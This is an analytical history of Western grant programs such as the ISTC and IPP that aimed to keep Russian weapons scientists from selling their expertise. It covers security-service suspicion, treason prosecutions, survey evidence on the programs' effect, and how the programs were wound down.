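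In Issues in Science and Technology, Tucker calls the ISTC's work a new type of arms control that relies on openness and scientific cooperation rather than formal verification. He thinks it suits biological weapons because their spread depends so much on whether individual scientists share what they know. That is a good argument for using grants against brain drain, since a donor who knows the scientists has some chance of hearing about a foreign offer. It is a much weaker argument for using grants to find out whether a state is still making weapons, because the state can keep the people who make them out of the grant program. Tucker himself wanted Washington to keep pressing Russia diplomatically to be more open about its past weapons program and its current defensive work.

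## Working under the host's security service

Russia's counterintelligence service disliked the openness that Tucker admired in the ISTC's projects. A project that showed foreigners who worked at an institute, and on what, could look to Moscow like an intelligence operation that paid the scientists. The service, called the FSK in early 1995 and later renamed the FSB, watched foreign donors and the scientists they paid both before and after the name change.

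### The Russian case against the programs

According to GAO, IPP participants in Russia had to state on their payment forms whether they had WMD experience, and the money went into their personal bank accounts. The organizations that paid them therefore held the names, backgrounds and bank details of thousands of people, many of them short of money, which is information an intelligence officer looking for recruits would also have wanted. It is hard to imagine the American government agreeing to a similar Russian program for underemployed warhead designers at Los Alamos, with Russian bomb designers overseeing the projects and Russian auditors allowed to visit.

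American national laboratories, including the two that design nuclear warheads, oversaw the technical work and finances of IPP projects. Russia had signed an agreement that set the terms for the ISTC, but the American and Russian governments had no agreement covering IPP.

Russians also thought the Americans were getting a bargain. IPP's partner companies joined to develop products from Russian research, and the researchers cost them very little. In 2001, according to Times Higher Education, the Russian Academy of Sciences estimated that Russia had lost about $6 billion in intellectual property to the West in ten years through licenses and joint research. The Academy was defending a controversial order at the time, so it had a reason to want a large number. Ivan Safranchuk, an arms control specialist in Moscow, called threat reduction as a whole a cheap way to "decrease the military potential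 of your probable enemy or rival."

In May 2001, the United States and Russia were arguing over a plutonium storage plant that the Americans were helping to build at Mayak. The Americans wanted proof that the plutonium stored there came from weapons. Gennady Khromov, a Russian negotiator, complained to the Associated Press that to prove this, "we're being asked to strip naked and show everything we have." The head of the Pentagon program replied that there were ways to guarantee it without revealing secrets.

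The Russian case offers strong evidence of what the programs could reveal, but weaker evidence on whether anyone used a grant to buy secrets. IPP's managers had defended their program partly because it showed Americans the condition of the Russian nuclear complex. Russian officials cleared every ISTC proposal before donors saw it, and the institutes agreed in writing which rooms and records inspectors could see.

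### The 1995 report on Soros

The suspicion of George Soros was older than his grants to scientists. Khokhlova and Klimentov (2026), in *Almighty Soros*, write that after he set up his first Soviet foundation, the Cultural Initiative, in 1988, the KGB accused him in a memorandum to the Communist Party's leadership of colluding with Western intelligence. (The dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov had warned Soros of a different danger, that his money would end up with the KGB.)

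In January 1995 a Moscow newspaper published a leaked FSK report on American organizations in Russia. The report called the Cultural Initiative a branch of the CIA and gave inflated figures for Soros's projects. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *KGB-Era Suspicions Lurk Within Russia's Refurbished Spy Agency*, it also accused Soros of using grants to buy secret scientific information. The report recommended more counterintelligence work, stricter secrecy laws and a clampdown on Russian scientists' contacts with Westerners. The FSK did not deny that the document was real.

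The first ISF grants would have been a very odd way to buy secrets, since applicants qualified with articles that anyone could read. The later research grants give the charge a little more substance, because the foreign scientists who reviewed the proposals learned what thousands of Russian teams planned to work on. That information was useful, though not necessarily secret. The report's other targets make it harder to take seriously. They included Harvard, the Heritage Foundation and "practically all Peace Corps volunteers," who supposedly had secret orders from American companies to study the Russian market.

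Other parts of the Russian state took Soros's side. The science minister, Boris Saltykov, said the report proved that taxpayers, including poor scientists, were supporting "incompetent idlers" in the security service. A committee of the Duma, the lower house of parliament, asked the service to comment and got no answer. The committee held a hearing on 20 February 1995, thanked Soros for supporting Russian science and recommended tax breaks for his foundation. Its chairman, Nikolai Vorontsov, believed the documents had probably come from a research institute linked to the service, where people still thought in Cold War terms.

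The service replied that it considered the foundation a threat to Russian security and would keep it under surveillance. Parliament was divided too. In May the chairman of the Duma's security committee circulated a note accusing Soros of trying to change the mentality of Russian society. Vorontsov found several errors in the note.

Soros did phase out the Cultural Initiative that year, but he blamed mismanagement, according to The Moscow Times' *Open Society to Replace Soros' Cultural Initiative*. The hearing shows that in 1995 a donor with friends in the science ministry and parliament could survive an attack by the security service. Twenty years later, Russia banned his foundation as a threat to state security, according to Reuters' *Russia Bans George Soros Foundation as State Security ‘Threat’* (2015).

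### The 2001 order to report foreign contacts

The next big dispute concerned ordinary scientists. On 24 May 2001 the Academy of Sciences gave laboratory heads until 1 June to report any grants, cooperation agreements or visits involving foreigners, according to Lambroschini (2001) of Radio Free Europe. Times Higher Education's *Kiss glasnost goodbye, top scientists told* says that a document on preventing damage to Russia had been circulating among the institutes since the start of the year. The two dates may refer to different stages of the same order.

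Accounts also differ on whom the order covered. Richard Todaro, writing for the American Physical Society, says that all 55,000 researchers at the Academy's 357 institutes had to report their international activities, even sending an article to a foreign journal. But the passage quoted by the Associated Press called for "constant control" over trips by researchers with access to state secrets. A genetics institute in Moscow then told its scientists to report all contacts with foreign colleagues. A director unsure how the security service would interpret the order had good reason to apply it broadly.

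The Academy called the order routine. Its spokesman said it was meant to keep scientists with little business experience from giving away too much in negotiations. That was a problem in the 1990s, but it does not explain why a geneticist should have to report a visitor.

Foreign scientists protested, and Soros threatened to stop his work in Russia. On 19 June the Academy's governing body rescinded the order, but it told nobody until July. Norman Neureiter, the US secretary of state's science adviser, said the replacement covered only secret programs, which employed 5 percent of the Academy's people. That would be about 2,750 of the 55,000 researchers. But the journal Science reported that the new rule required scientists to tell their supervisors in writing about any foreign activities. If so, the Academy had given up less than Neureiter thought.

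The order mattered because it subjected scientists who did open research to some of the tighter rules that had always applied at the bomb-design laboratories. It did not cover those laboratories, which belonged to Minatom.

### Danilov and Sutyagin

Two treason cases made the order more frightening. Igor Sutyagin, who studied relations between soldiers and civilians at a Moscow institute, had been in prison since October 1999 on charges of passing classified information to foreign intelligence services. He and his colleagues said he had no access to secrets. Valentin Danilov headed a physics center at a technical university in Krasnoyarsk. The authorities jailed him in February 2001 and charged him two months later with selling state secrets to a Chinese company. According to Daniel Mattis, an American physicist who campaigned for both men, Danilov had signed a legal contract between his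 university and the company, and the information in it had been declassified in 1992.

Neither Todaro nor the Associated Press mentions money from the ISTC, IPP or any similar program in either case. Danilov's case was still a warning to anyone who took foreign money, because the contract he signed had his university's name on it and did not protect him. A scientist on an ISTC project was probably safer, since his own government had consented to the work in writing. IPP had no such agreement.

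Danilov's case is also awkward for the donors. Western governments had worried for years about Russian experts helping China with missiles and other weapons. If his information was secret, the Russian authorities had stopped the kind of sale that the programs existed to prevent, but if Mattis was right, they had jailed a man for selling information that was already public.

### How suspicion slowed the work, and how some managers kept access

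A 1993 Russian law made the design, operation and security arrangements of nuclear weapons facilities a state secret. An American who asked about a building's layout, perhaps to install equipment there, could be asking a Russian colleague to break the law. The law helps explain some of the obstacles auditors met, such as not being allowed to see the Avangard plant or read scientists' résumés.

The cause was sometimes politics rather than secrecy. In 2001 Russia was expelling 50 American diplomats in a dispute over spying, and an analyst who had seen the list said about a dozen of them worked on threat reduction. The Americans were also becoming more cautious. Scientists at the Kurchatov Institute said their American partners were introducing financing procedures that could set back some projects.

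Direct ties between laboratories were one way around these problems. *The Lessons of U.S.-Russian Materials Security Cooperation* (2011) examines a related program that protected Russian nuclear material from theft. American laboratory directors paid for the early cooperation from their discretionary funds, so they did not have to wait for Washington. The program's annual funding rose from about $41 million in 1995 to $99 million in 1996. According to the study, the program worked best when officials set the goals and found the money while scientists drew up the technical plans and built trust with the Russians. It stagnated after the late 1990s mainly because officials in both countries had taken too much control.

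Many of the people interviewed for the study worked at American laboratories, which had their own reasons to want less supervision. Like the Russians, American laboratory staff and junior officials were secretive. They kept sending the researcher to headquarters because they feared punishment for revealing the program's secrets or criticizing it.

Scientists who trusted each other still could not overrule the FSB, but a Russian colleague might argue for an American's visit and know which requests would cause trouble. It also helped to offer the security service something it might want. The United States paid for a $3 million system to protect the reactors at the Kurchatov Institute, and the institute later won contracts for security systems for the Russian navy. A Russian contractor could presumably enter a naval base much more easily than an American one.

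### The hypersonics cases

The programs for weapons scientists ended long ago in Russia, but the treason cases have multiplied. One group of defendants studied flight at several times the speed of sound, which is useful for missiles. *The Old to Prison, the Young to the Exit* (2026), from T-invariant, an outlet that covers Russian science, traces the cases against them to an arrest in May 2015. The authorities detained Vladimir Lapygin that month, according to AFP's *Russia jails space engineer for 7 years for treason* (2016). Most of the later cases involve the Khristianovich Institute of Theoretical and Applied Mechanics in Novosibirsk.

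| Scientist | Position | Sentence | What is known about the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vladimir Lapygin | Engineer at a rocket institute, lecturer in Moscow | 7 years, September 2016 | The court called the whole case top secret |
| Alexander Kuranov | Head of a St Petersburg institute | 7 years, April 2024 | He cooperated and reportedly testified against colleagues |
| Anatoly Maslov | Chief researcher, Khristianovich Institute | 14 years, May 2024 | Allegedly gave details of the hypersonic weapons program to a foreign government |
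| Alexander Shiplyuk | Former director, Khristianovich Institute | 15 years, September 2024 | He said the information was publicly available online |
| Valery Zvegintsev | Founder of a laboratory at the Khristianovich Institute | 12.5 years, May 2026 | Reportedly a paper on gas dynamics in a foreign journal |
| Vladislav Galkin | Associate professor in Tomsk, Zvegintsev's co-author | 12.5 years, May 2026 | The same paper |

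The Moscow Times' *Russian Hypersonic Flight Scientist Jailed 15 Years for Treason* (2024) cites a BBC count of 11 hypersonics researchers caught up in treason cases. One man not listed in the table was sentenced to 12 years in June 2023. His lawyer told The Insider that the case rested on publicly available reports for a joint project with a European institute.

Zvegintsev is 82, according to Mark Trevelyan of Reuters. The Moscow Times' *Novosibirsk Court Jails 2 Hypersonic Researchers for Treason* (2026) reports that the authorities arrested him and Galkin in 2023. Their appeal opened behind closed doors on 29 October 2026. The court adjourned it for a medical examination of Galkin, whose relatives say he has an illness that should keep him out of prison, according to Kommersant.

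Prosecutions have spread well beyond hypersonics. Memorial's *We Will Imprison This One and Buy That One* cites T-invariant's count of 89 people prosecuted between 2022 and March 2025, including 64 scientists and 18 students. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Hypersonic paranoia* (2024) describes the arrest of Dmitry Kolker, a laser physicist with advanced pancreatic cancer. Officers took him from his hospital bed and flew him to a Moscow prison in summer 2022, and he died two days later. In July 2026 a Moscow judge ordered the detention of a space researcher, according to The Moscow Times' *Moscow Judge Orders Detention of Space Researcher on Treason Allegations* (2026).

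The courts sit in secret, so outsiders cannot check whether any of these people revealed anything that was not already public. Colleagues' reactions are easier to observe. After Maslov's arrest, the Khristianovich Institute wrote that the prosecutions were already causing "an unprecedented outflow of young scientists from this area," according to JURIST's *Scientist in Russia hypersonic missile program jailed, accused of treason* (2022). Four years later, T-invariant found that young researchers who had planned careers in hypersonics were leaving science altogether.

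The reporting rule that the Academy withdrew in 2001 has returned in a stronger form. Since 1 March 2026, Russian scientists have needed permission from the science ministry and the FSB to join research projects with foreigners, and the authorities can take up to 70 days to decide, according to Russian Life's *Research under Surveillance* (2025). The ISTC's rules gave the host government 30 days. This time the Academy's president, Gennady Krasnikov, defended the plan as good for Russian science, The New Times reported. T-invariant's *Research Troops* (2025) argues that the ministry and the Academy needed the law more than the FSB did, and that its drafters overlooked how much work the reviews would take.

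### Did the security service also stop brain drain?

In early 1996, FSB officers told the press that they were responsible for preventing scientists from emigrating. The state had already stopped the Makeyev missile specialists at the airport in 1992. The National Research Council's committee thought foreign recruiters had less chance at Arzamas-16 than elsewhere, partly because the government controlled the staff tightly.

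For people who still worked at closed institutes, the security service probably served part of the grants' purpose. The two could also reinforce each other, because a salary at home was more useful to a designer who could not easily leave, and it gave the designer less reason to try.

The service could do much less to stop knowledge from leaving in other ways. A travel ban did not stop scientists from sending information by e-mail, and the service had no authority over someone like Danilenko, who had moved to Ukraine. The two missile firms that sent employees to Iran on falsified documents evaded the service for a time. It also had little reason to interfere when Moscow itself had approved a sale.

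The FSB's methods also made it harder to learn about foreign offers. In the late 1990s, many Russian biologists told American officials that Iranians had approached them. A scientist who fears a treason charge for talking to any foreigner has a reason not to tell the FSB or an American colleague about such an offer. Under the 2026 rules, he is also much less likely to have an American colleague.

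## Measuring whether the programs kept scientists from selling knowledge

A redirection program works if a scientist who would have sold his knowledge decides not to. That is hard to measure, because nobody can count the sales a program prevented, and any that went ahead may have stayed secret. In the early 2000s, Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber instead asked 602 Russian scientists whether they would consider working in a country such as Iran or North Korea. About a fifth said they would. Scientists with Western grants were roughly half as likely to say so as those without, which is the best evidence that the programs helped. But the survey did not cover the laboratories that designed Russia's nuclear weapons.

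### Why the number of known cases is not enough

Inspectors may notice stolen plutonium because some is missing, but a scientist who sells his knowledge still has it afterward. The Acronym Institute pointed out that the international safeguards on nuclear material had virtually no counterpart for expertise.

The small number of known cases therefore doesn't show whether the programs worked. The table uses invented numbers and assumes that one sale in ten is discovered.

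| | The program halves sales | The program changes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists who would sell without it | 100 | 50 |
| Scientists who sell anyway | 50 | 50 |
| Cases that come to light | 5 | 5 |

Investigators would find five cases either way. To tell the two situations apart, they would need to know how many scientists would have sold knowledge without the program, and nobody had an estimate in 1992.

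Neither the number of people a program paid nor the amount it spent shows whether it kept scientists from selling knowledge, since either figure could be the same in both columns. The ISTC could report 21,000 participants by mid-1998 without knowing how many had ever been tempted to sell. A working group complained in *Beyond Nunn-Lugar* (Sokolski and Riisager, 2002) that the measures of success for the Nunn-Lugar programs were "egregiously vague."

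### Ball and Gerber's survey

Ball was a national security analyst at Lawrence Livermore, and Gerber is a sociologist at the University of Wisconsin. They surveyed physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 institutes across Russia, according to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of a talk Ball gave in December 2004. The State Department's ISTC program paid for the survey to find out what its grants had achieved. Minatom would not let the researchers into its institutes, so they looked elsewhere for scientists whose fields could be relevant to weapons.

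Half of the respondents had received a Western grant, 12 percent had applied without success, and 38 percent had never applied. Ball knew of no earlier study that had systematically compared participants in the American programs with nonparticipants.

The central question was whether a scientist would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work in his own field. Overall, 21 percent, or about 126 people, were willing, with 12 percent willing among scientists with a Western grant and 25 percent among those without one. Older scientists, women and people who lived in or near Moscow were less willing. Scientists who had done weapons-related research were neither more nor less willing than those who had not.

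A 2005 conference paper, also called *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, reported that Russian grants made no such difference. This helps answer the objection that grants go to successful scientists, who have less reason to leave. If success were the whole explanation, scientists with Russian grants would also have been less willing to leave.

The percentages are slightly inconsistent. If half of the respondents had Western grants, 12 and 25 percent should average about 18.5 percent, not 21. Some of the figures may be adjusted for other differences between the groups, or may exclude people who did not answer. If the 21 percent is right and one of the other two figures is wrong, the gap between the groups is either 8 or 18 points instead of 13. With about 300 people in each group, chance alone would rarely produce even an 8-point gap. The uncertainty is somewhat larger than this suggests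 because the scientists came from only 20 institutes, and colleagues often think alike.

In *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, Ball and Gerber (2005) judged the assistance programs successful overall but warned that policymakers still had to deal with the fifth of surveyed scientists who said they would consider working in rogue states.

### How much the answers prove

Answers to the question did not necessarily show whether a scientist would help build weapons. A biologist who would take a teaching post in Tehran could truthfully say yes, while a physicist willing to advise a foreign missile program by e-mail could say no because he would never leave Novosibirsk.

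People also consider many things they never do. Meduza's *Roughly a quarter of Russians say they are thinking about moving away* (2016) reports that 24 percent of Russians in a 2016 survey by the Levada Center, a Russian polling organization, had at least thought about moving abroad permanently, but only about half a percent actually emigrate, or about one for every 48 who had thought about it. If the same ratio held for Ball and Gerber's scientists, only two or three of the 126 would have gone.

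The ratio also allows a rough estimate of the grants' possible effect. If a grant itself lowered willingness by 13 points, about 2,700 fewer of the ISTC's 21,000 participants would have considered such a move, and about 57 fewer would have made it. This is only an illustration, since Levada asked about any country outside the former Soviet Union, and many ISTC participants had no weapons knowledge. But it shows that a grant program could have an important effect on a few dozen people without noticeably changing the emigration figures.

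It is harder to know whether the grants caused the 13-point gap. The scientists with Western grants had wanted them, and foreign reviewers had liked their proposals. Many probably already had friends and prospects in the West, which would make a job in Iran less attractive with or without a grant. Russian grants don't select for Western contacts in the same way, so the scientists who held them are an imperfect comparison. Rejected applicants for Western grants would be a better comparison, because they had also wanted Western money. But there were only about 72 of them, and the 25 percent figure combines them with people who had never applied.

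Respondents who hoped for another Western grant also had a reason to give a reassuring answer if they guessed that the study was American.

Ball and Gerber's journal abstract misleadingly describes the respondents as "Russian WMD scientists." Some had done weapons-related research, but none worked at Minatom's bomb-design laboratories. Since past weapons work made no difference to the answers, the results may still apply to weapons scientists elsewhere. It would be riskier to apply them to the bomb designers in Sarov or Snezhinsk, because they lived behind fences and the government knew who they were.

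### Tikhonov's survey of nuclear and missile workers

The sociologist Valentin Tikhonov did reach those cities. For *Russia's Nuclear and Missile Complex* (2001), written for the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institution, he surveyed workers in Sarov, Snezhinsk and three other closed nuclear cities, and at three missile enterprises. One of the enterprises was in Miass, where recruiters for North Korea had been active in 1992.

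More than 62 percent of the nuclear workers surveyed earned less than $50 a month, 58 percent had to take second jobs, and 89 percent said living conditions had worsened since 1992. One respondent did not mind who hired him, because "the main thing is that I should be paid money."

| Group | What they said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists without a Western grant (Ball and Gerber) | Would consider working in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea | 25% |
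| Scientists with a Western grant (Ball and Gerber) | The same | 12% |
| Nuclear city workers (Tikhonov) | Would like to work outside Russia | 14% |
| Nuclear city workers (Tikhonov) | Were interested in moving "any place at all" | 6% |
| Missile workers (Tikhonov) | Would like to emigrate | 25% |
| Missile workers (Tikhonov) | Would work in another country's military complex | 21% |

The two surveys asked different questions, so the shares are not directly comparable. Most people who want to work abroad presumably want to go to Germany or the United States rather than North Korea. Tikhonov's last figure is the most worrying, because those missile workers were willing to do military work for a foreign state. But he did not name a state, so the figure could include workers who would have done this only for a friendly one.

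Weiner (2011), in *Politics, bureaucracy, and the proliferation of nuclear knowledge*, writes that polls showed many Russian WMD experts were willing to work on military programs for countries such as North Korea and Iran. This claims more than either survey supports, because Ball and Gerber named the countries but asked about work in the scientist's own field, while Tikhonov's missile workers spoke of military work without naming a country.

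Tikhonov's figures also make it harder to explain willingness to leave by poverty alone. The missile workers were less likely than the nuclear workers to need a second job (28 percent against 58 percent) or to say conditions had worsened, yet a larger share of them wanted to leave. This may be because the missile cities were less isolated and had fewer restrictions, which made moving abroad seem more realistic.

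### Why were there so few known cases?

Grants cannot be the main reason that so few cases came to light in 1992 and 1993. The ISTC funded its first projects only in 1994, and Soros's first payments, in 1993, went to scientists who published openly. Yet "the feared mass exodus of weapons experts never occurred," according to Weiner (quoted in Fedchenko 2012, *Our Own Worst Enemy?*).

Patriotism probably helped keep scientists from selling knowledge. According to the Wilson Center, Ball found that Russian scientists felt strongly responsible for how others used their research and put the national interest above their own. Most also approved of controls on weapons researchers' right to work abroad. People like to describe themselves as responsible, so their support for controls that could cost them money is more convincing. But *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment*, a later paper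 based on a survey of 602 Russian scientists, found that younger ones were more likely to put individual interests first. A program that relied on patriotism would therefore have become less safe as the Soviet generation retired.

Exit controls better explain why bomb designers stayed than why other weapons scientists did. In their introduction to Tikhonov's report, Pikayev and Wolfsthal wrote that they knew of only one large group that had tried to leave, the missile experts bound for North Korea in 1992. That group came from Miass, where controls were looser than in the closed nuclear cities. Exit controls also could not stop scientists from sending advice by fax or e-mail. Biologists outside the military laboratories could travel, and some went to Iran.

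Demand was weaker than the newspapers assumed, at least for some kinds of expert. Domaradskij, the former director at Obolensk, twice offered to sell his expertise and got no reply. Foreign governments could also get help from other states, which reduced their need to recruit individual scientists. An article summarized by CISAC, a security research center at Stanford, describes states such as Pakistan as hubs that helped others with their nuclear and missile programs. Russia was exporting nuclear and missile technology to Iran, according to the working group in Sokolski and Riisager. But Iran approached biologists many times in the late 1990s, so weak demand cannot explain why most of them refused.

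Another explanation is that weapons scientists who needed money could earn it in Russia outside science. The National Research Council's *Emigration of Scientists and Engineers* (1996) argues that the Soviet Union had built a larger scientific workforce than its economy could support, so many people would have had to find other work anyway. Schweitzer's *Redirection and Erosion of Russian Brainpower* (2000) reports that few weapons experts had sold secrets but tens of thousands had left their laboratories to become traders and handymen in Russian cities. A memo from PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who study the region, cites estimates that only 5 to 10 percent of the researchers who left Russian science looked for permanent work abroad. Becoming a trader wasted a physicist's training, but it was a fairly good outcome for nonproliferation and cost the donors nothing.

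Russia's recovery matters mainly for the years after 2000. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates* mentions the nuclear industry's commercial success, which left scientists less in need of foreign money, and the growing influence of the security services. By about 2002, over a third of Russian university students in one poll said they would consider working in a closed nuclear city. But the recovery came too late to explain the 1990s, since most of Tikhonov's nuclear workers still earned less than $50 a month around the turn of the century.

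The grants were therefore most likely to matter between 1994 and about 2000, when the programs were paying thousands of scientists and the Russian state was not yet paying them properly. Iran was recruiting during the same period, and at least one of the scientists who refused was worried about losing his Western contacts. Even then, a grant probably worked together with the other causes, because someone who loved his country and could not easily leave it might need only a little money to turn down an offer.

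### The case for the programs, and Weiner's criticism

Ball told her Wilson Center audience that "the programs work." The conference paper urged the United States to keep funding them and not to declare victory too early. Schweitzer agrees that the ISTC worked. Both had ties to the programs, Schweitzer as the ISTC's first director and Ball through her laboratory and the survey's funding. But Weiner, a critic, accepts that American money was the only or main income of some weapons scientists during the worst years, and that it kept some institutes open.

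Supporters can also defend the programs as a kind of insurance. Weiner calculates that the United States spent more than $1.2 billion from 1991 through 2008 on keeping weapons expertise from spreading. That is about $70 million a year, compared with nearly $1 billion a year for the Nunn-Lugar programs as a whole around 2002. If the money had even a small chance of keeping a key expert away from a hostile weapons program, it may have been worth spending. This is a reasonable argument for starting a program when its effects are uncertain, but it doesn't show whether the program worked. It would also justify any other program with the same cost and hoped-for benefit.

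Writing for the Arms Control Association, Weiner mainly criticizes the agencies running the programs for changing their goals to suit themselves. The programs were supposed to create permanent civilian jobs, but IPP and the science centers kept falling back on what officials called engagement, which meant paying scientists for short research projects. She explains that engagement was easier than creating jobs and much easier to count. IPP recorded the number of experts on its projects, the money its business partners invested, and the resulting licenses and patents. Neither IPP nor the science centers kept an accurate count of jobs or checked how many still existed a few years later. They could tell Congress that they had engaged tens of thousands of experts, but they had created a few thousand jobs at most.

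She finds the cause in each department's habits:

- The Defense Department chose American companies to convert weapons plants by its usual rule of taking the lowest bidder, even if the bidder had no experience in Russia. Many companies wanted to make cheap consumer goods. One scientist compared this to asking Los Alamos to produce baby diapers.
- The State Department was used to diplomacy, so it designed the science centers' selection process to keep the donor governments in agreement. It paid less attention to finding the most dangerous scientists or the projects most likely to lead to jobs.
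- The Energy Department left much of the power with its national laboratories. They argued over money and ignored headquarters' requests for better records, so IPP could not prove what it had achieved.

The programs also had no shared list of the most important experts and institutes, except to some extent in biology. Officials could not rule out that two programs were paying the same person for the same work. When several programs separately asked to visit the same site, some Russians concluded that the Americans had come to spy.

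Weiner believes these habits mattered more than Russian obstruction or tight budgets. Even with full Russian cooperation and much more money, she writes, the United States would have fallen behind in creating jobs. Britain reported better results in the closed cities, which offers some support for her view, although a stronger Russian economy also helped.

Weiner judges the programs mainly by the jobs they created, but a scientist doesn't need a permanent job to turn down an offer from Iran. If the crisis lasted about eight years and short grants supported him throughout, the grants did what the donors most needed, even if he later went back to weapons work in Russia. The interests of American agencies also can't fully explain the preference for short research projects, because the ISTC's European and Japanese donors paid for such projects too.

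The evidence for Weiner's criticism of the money spent on younger scientists is mixed. She argues that older experts were the greater risk because they had lost the most and had few skills that Russian companies wanted. But Ball and Gerber found that older scientists were less willing to consider working in a rogue state. The older ones still knew more about weapons, and the survey did not cover the young people in the nuclear complex whom Weiner had in mind. A program manager would have to consider both what a scientist knew and how tempted he was, and in Russia knowledge and temptation seem to have been greatest in different age groups.

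Weiner is right about measurement. Agencies that had to defend their budgets every year had little reason to look for evidence that might embarrass them. She recommends that programs publish how they choose projects and measure success, and that nongovernmental organizations regularly review the programs. These steps would have exposed the weak job figures earlier, but they would not have shown how many sales of knowledge the programs prevented, because no agency had that number.

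### What evidence would separate the explanations

A better study would compare scientists who received grants with similar scientists who did not, and track what both groups actually did. Ganguli did this for Soros's grants, but she could measure only publications and ordinary emigration. If a program for weapons scientists had more eligible applicants than it could fund, it could choose among them by lottery, and the applicants not chosen would form a fair comparison group.

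Even a study that assigned grants by lottery would probably be too small to detect an effect on sales. Suppose that grants reduced the number of scientists who sell their knowledge from 5 in 1,000 to 2.5. By standard statistical rules, a study would need about 9,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting this, even if investigators discovered every sale. If they discovered one sale in ten, the study would need over 90,000 people in each group, more than the 60,000 experienced specialists Schweitzer estimated there were in total. Researchers would have to study something more common, such as how many scientists received foreign offers and whether they reported them.

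The explanations also predict different patterns, which historians could look for if the records became available.

| Main reason for the small number of sales | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| Grants | More sales at similar institutes that received no money, or where grants ended before salaries recovered |
| Patriotism | Many offers that scientists refused, even when they were unpaid and free to travel |
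| Exit controls | Many blocked trips, and more sales from open cities than from closed ones |
| Weak demand | Few offers, and scientists such as Domaradskij who could not find a buyer |
| Russia's recovery | Many sales in the 1990s that fell as each institute's pay improved |

The buyers' files would be the most useful evidence. An Iranian recruiter's notes could show whom he approached, how many refused and what reasons they gave, and could include offers that no Russian or American heard about. Russian records of denied travel permits would show how often the state stopped scientists from traveling, but not whether they had meant to sell knowledge.

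## Ending the programs: graduation, Russia's withdrawal and what remains

Donors could not measure how many sales of weapons knowledge their grants had prevented, so they needed another way to decide when to stop. The US State Department "graduated" an institute once it could support itself without regular American grants, and in 2008 the department planned to keep graduating institutes until 2012. Russia decided to leave the ISTC in August 2010, before the planned graduations were due to end. The ISTC closed its Moscow office in July 2015 and moved to Kazakhstan. Russia also refused to extend the Nunn-Lugar agreement, which expired in June 2013. In January 2026 President Donald Trump ordered American agencies to withdraw from the ISTC's counterpart in Kyiv.

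### How an institute graduated

In the 1990s the State Department mainly wanted to keep weapons scientists where they were until the crisis passed. *Detailed Information on the Nonproliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction Expertise Assessment*, a White House assessment of the program, says that the strategy changed around 2003. Scientists' finances had improved, so the department began to favor projects that would help institutes support themselves financially.

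According to GAO, the department considered whether an institute paid salaries regularly and whether it could attract money from other sources. Richard Stratford, a State Department official, told Congress that the two science centers' member countries had thousands of institutes, of which the department treated about 200 as priorities (Stratford 2008, *Science Centers Program*). It judged many of these to be self-sufficient already and sorted the rest by the year in which it expected them to become so. Each would have its own plan. Some might find commercial partners, but the department expected many to rely on larger grants from their own governments. It aimed to graduate about 20 institutes a year.

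| Year | Institutes in US-funded civilian research | Institutes or scientists graduated |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 430 | 16 |
| 2004 | 460 | 24 |
| 2005 | 469 | 27 |
| 2006 | 473 | 31 |

These figures from the White House assessment are hard to interpret because the department counted "institutes and/or scientists" together, and it is unclear whether each number covers one year or all years up to then. If they are yearly totals of institutes, 98 had graduated by 2006, but if they are running totals, only 31 had.

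In 2005, the department estimated that one institute needed $806,000 in aid to become self-sufficient. At that rate, aid for all 200 priority institutes would have cost about $160 million, a modest sum equal to roughly three years of the program's budget.

By 2007 many institutes did not need charity. GAO's auditors visited one in Ukraine that had just finished a $500,000 renovation, with a marble foyer and a collection of fine art. Russia's foreign debt had also fallen, from about 96 percent of its gross domestic product in 1999 to about 5 percent.

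Graduation ended an institute's funding only if the other donors stopped too. The State Department graduated the Kurchatov Institute in fiscal year 2003 because it considered the institute rich enough to do without its support. The Energy Department, whose IPP program had no exit strategy, then funded six new projects at the institute and a company connected with it.

A bigger weakness was that the test measured an institute's health rather than the risk posed by individual scientists. An institute can pay its staff on time because it has dismissed half of them. Regular salaries were a good reason to stop funding an institute, but they did not show where its former employees were or who was paying them. The White House assessment found that the program had shown progress toward its long-term goals only to a "small extent," partly because nobody was properly tracking whether scientists stayed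 in peaceful work.

### The offer of partnership

A donor can also stop giving aid and keep contact by asking the host country to share the costs and the decisions. The State Department tried this in several countries. Belarus agreed to pay for items such as equipment on ISTC projects, and Ukraine and Azerbaijan each paid half the cost of some projects run through the STCU. The department also asked Russia to contribute to projects and staff salaries at the ISTC.

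According to Schweitzer, Western officials were willing to support the center if it stayed on its existing course, kept its tax and customs privileges, and got more of its project money from Russia. Russia could afford to contribute more, but the proposal had little appeal in Moscow. Russia would have been paying more for an organization designed for an emergency it considered over.

When Schweitzer arrived in 1992, he expected the center to last ten years. He later joined other foreigners in urging it to keep its existing approach. He now thinks this was a mistake, because it was easier to continue a program that worked well than to rethink it for a changed country. Contributions to projects began to fall in 2003. By 2006 Russian officials were saying the job was done, and some called the center a "competitor."

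The formal talks came later still. In December 2008 the center's board agreed on a statement about its transformation and asked Russia to confirm that the center was exempt from tax. Russia did so only orally, according to the U.S. Embassy in Moscow's *ISTC Governing Board in Moscow Approves Statement on Transformation*. According to the embassy's *ISTC Governing Board in Moscow Approves Working Group on Transformation*, the board set up a working group a year later with American and Russian chairs, mainly to answer Russian doubts about whether the center was still relevant. The board adopted the group's report on 14 July 2010, and four weeks later President Dmitry Medvedev signed a decree to withdraw Russia from the center.

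An equal partnership might have kept Russia in the center if the donors had offered one around 2003, when it still had supporters in the Russian government. By 2010 almost nobody in the government would have accepted the offer.

### Russia leaves the ISTC

Sergey Kislyak, Russia's ambassador in Washington, had helped negotiate the center's creation. He said in China Daily's *Russia abandons $1B Western aid to weapons program* (2011) that "the mission has been accomplished" and that the center was "a little bit outdated."

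WMD Junction lists other Russian complaints. Officials disliked the center's tax-free status, and the security agencies feared espionage. Most Soviet-era scientists had retired or died. Rosatom, which coordinated Russia's part in the center, had become a state corporation that competed with companies from the donor countries to sell nuclear power plants abroad. A columnist in a government newspaper wrote that the coordinator's role had become a burden for Rosatom.

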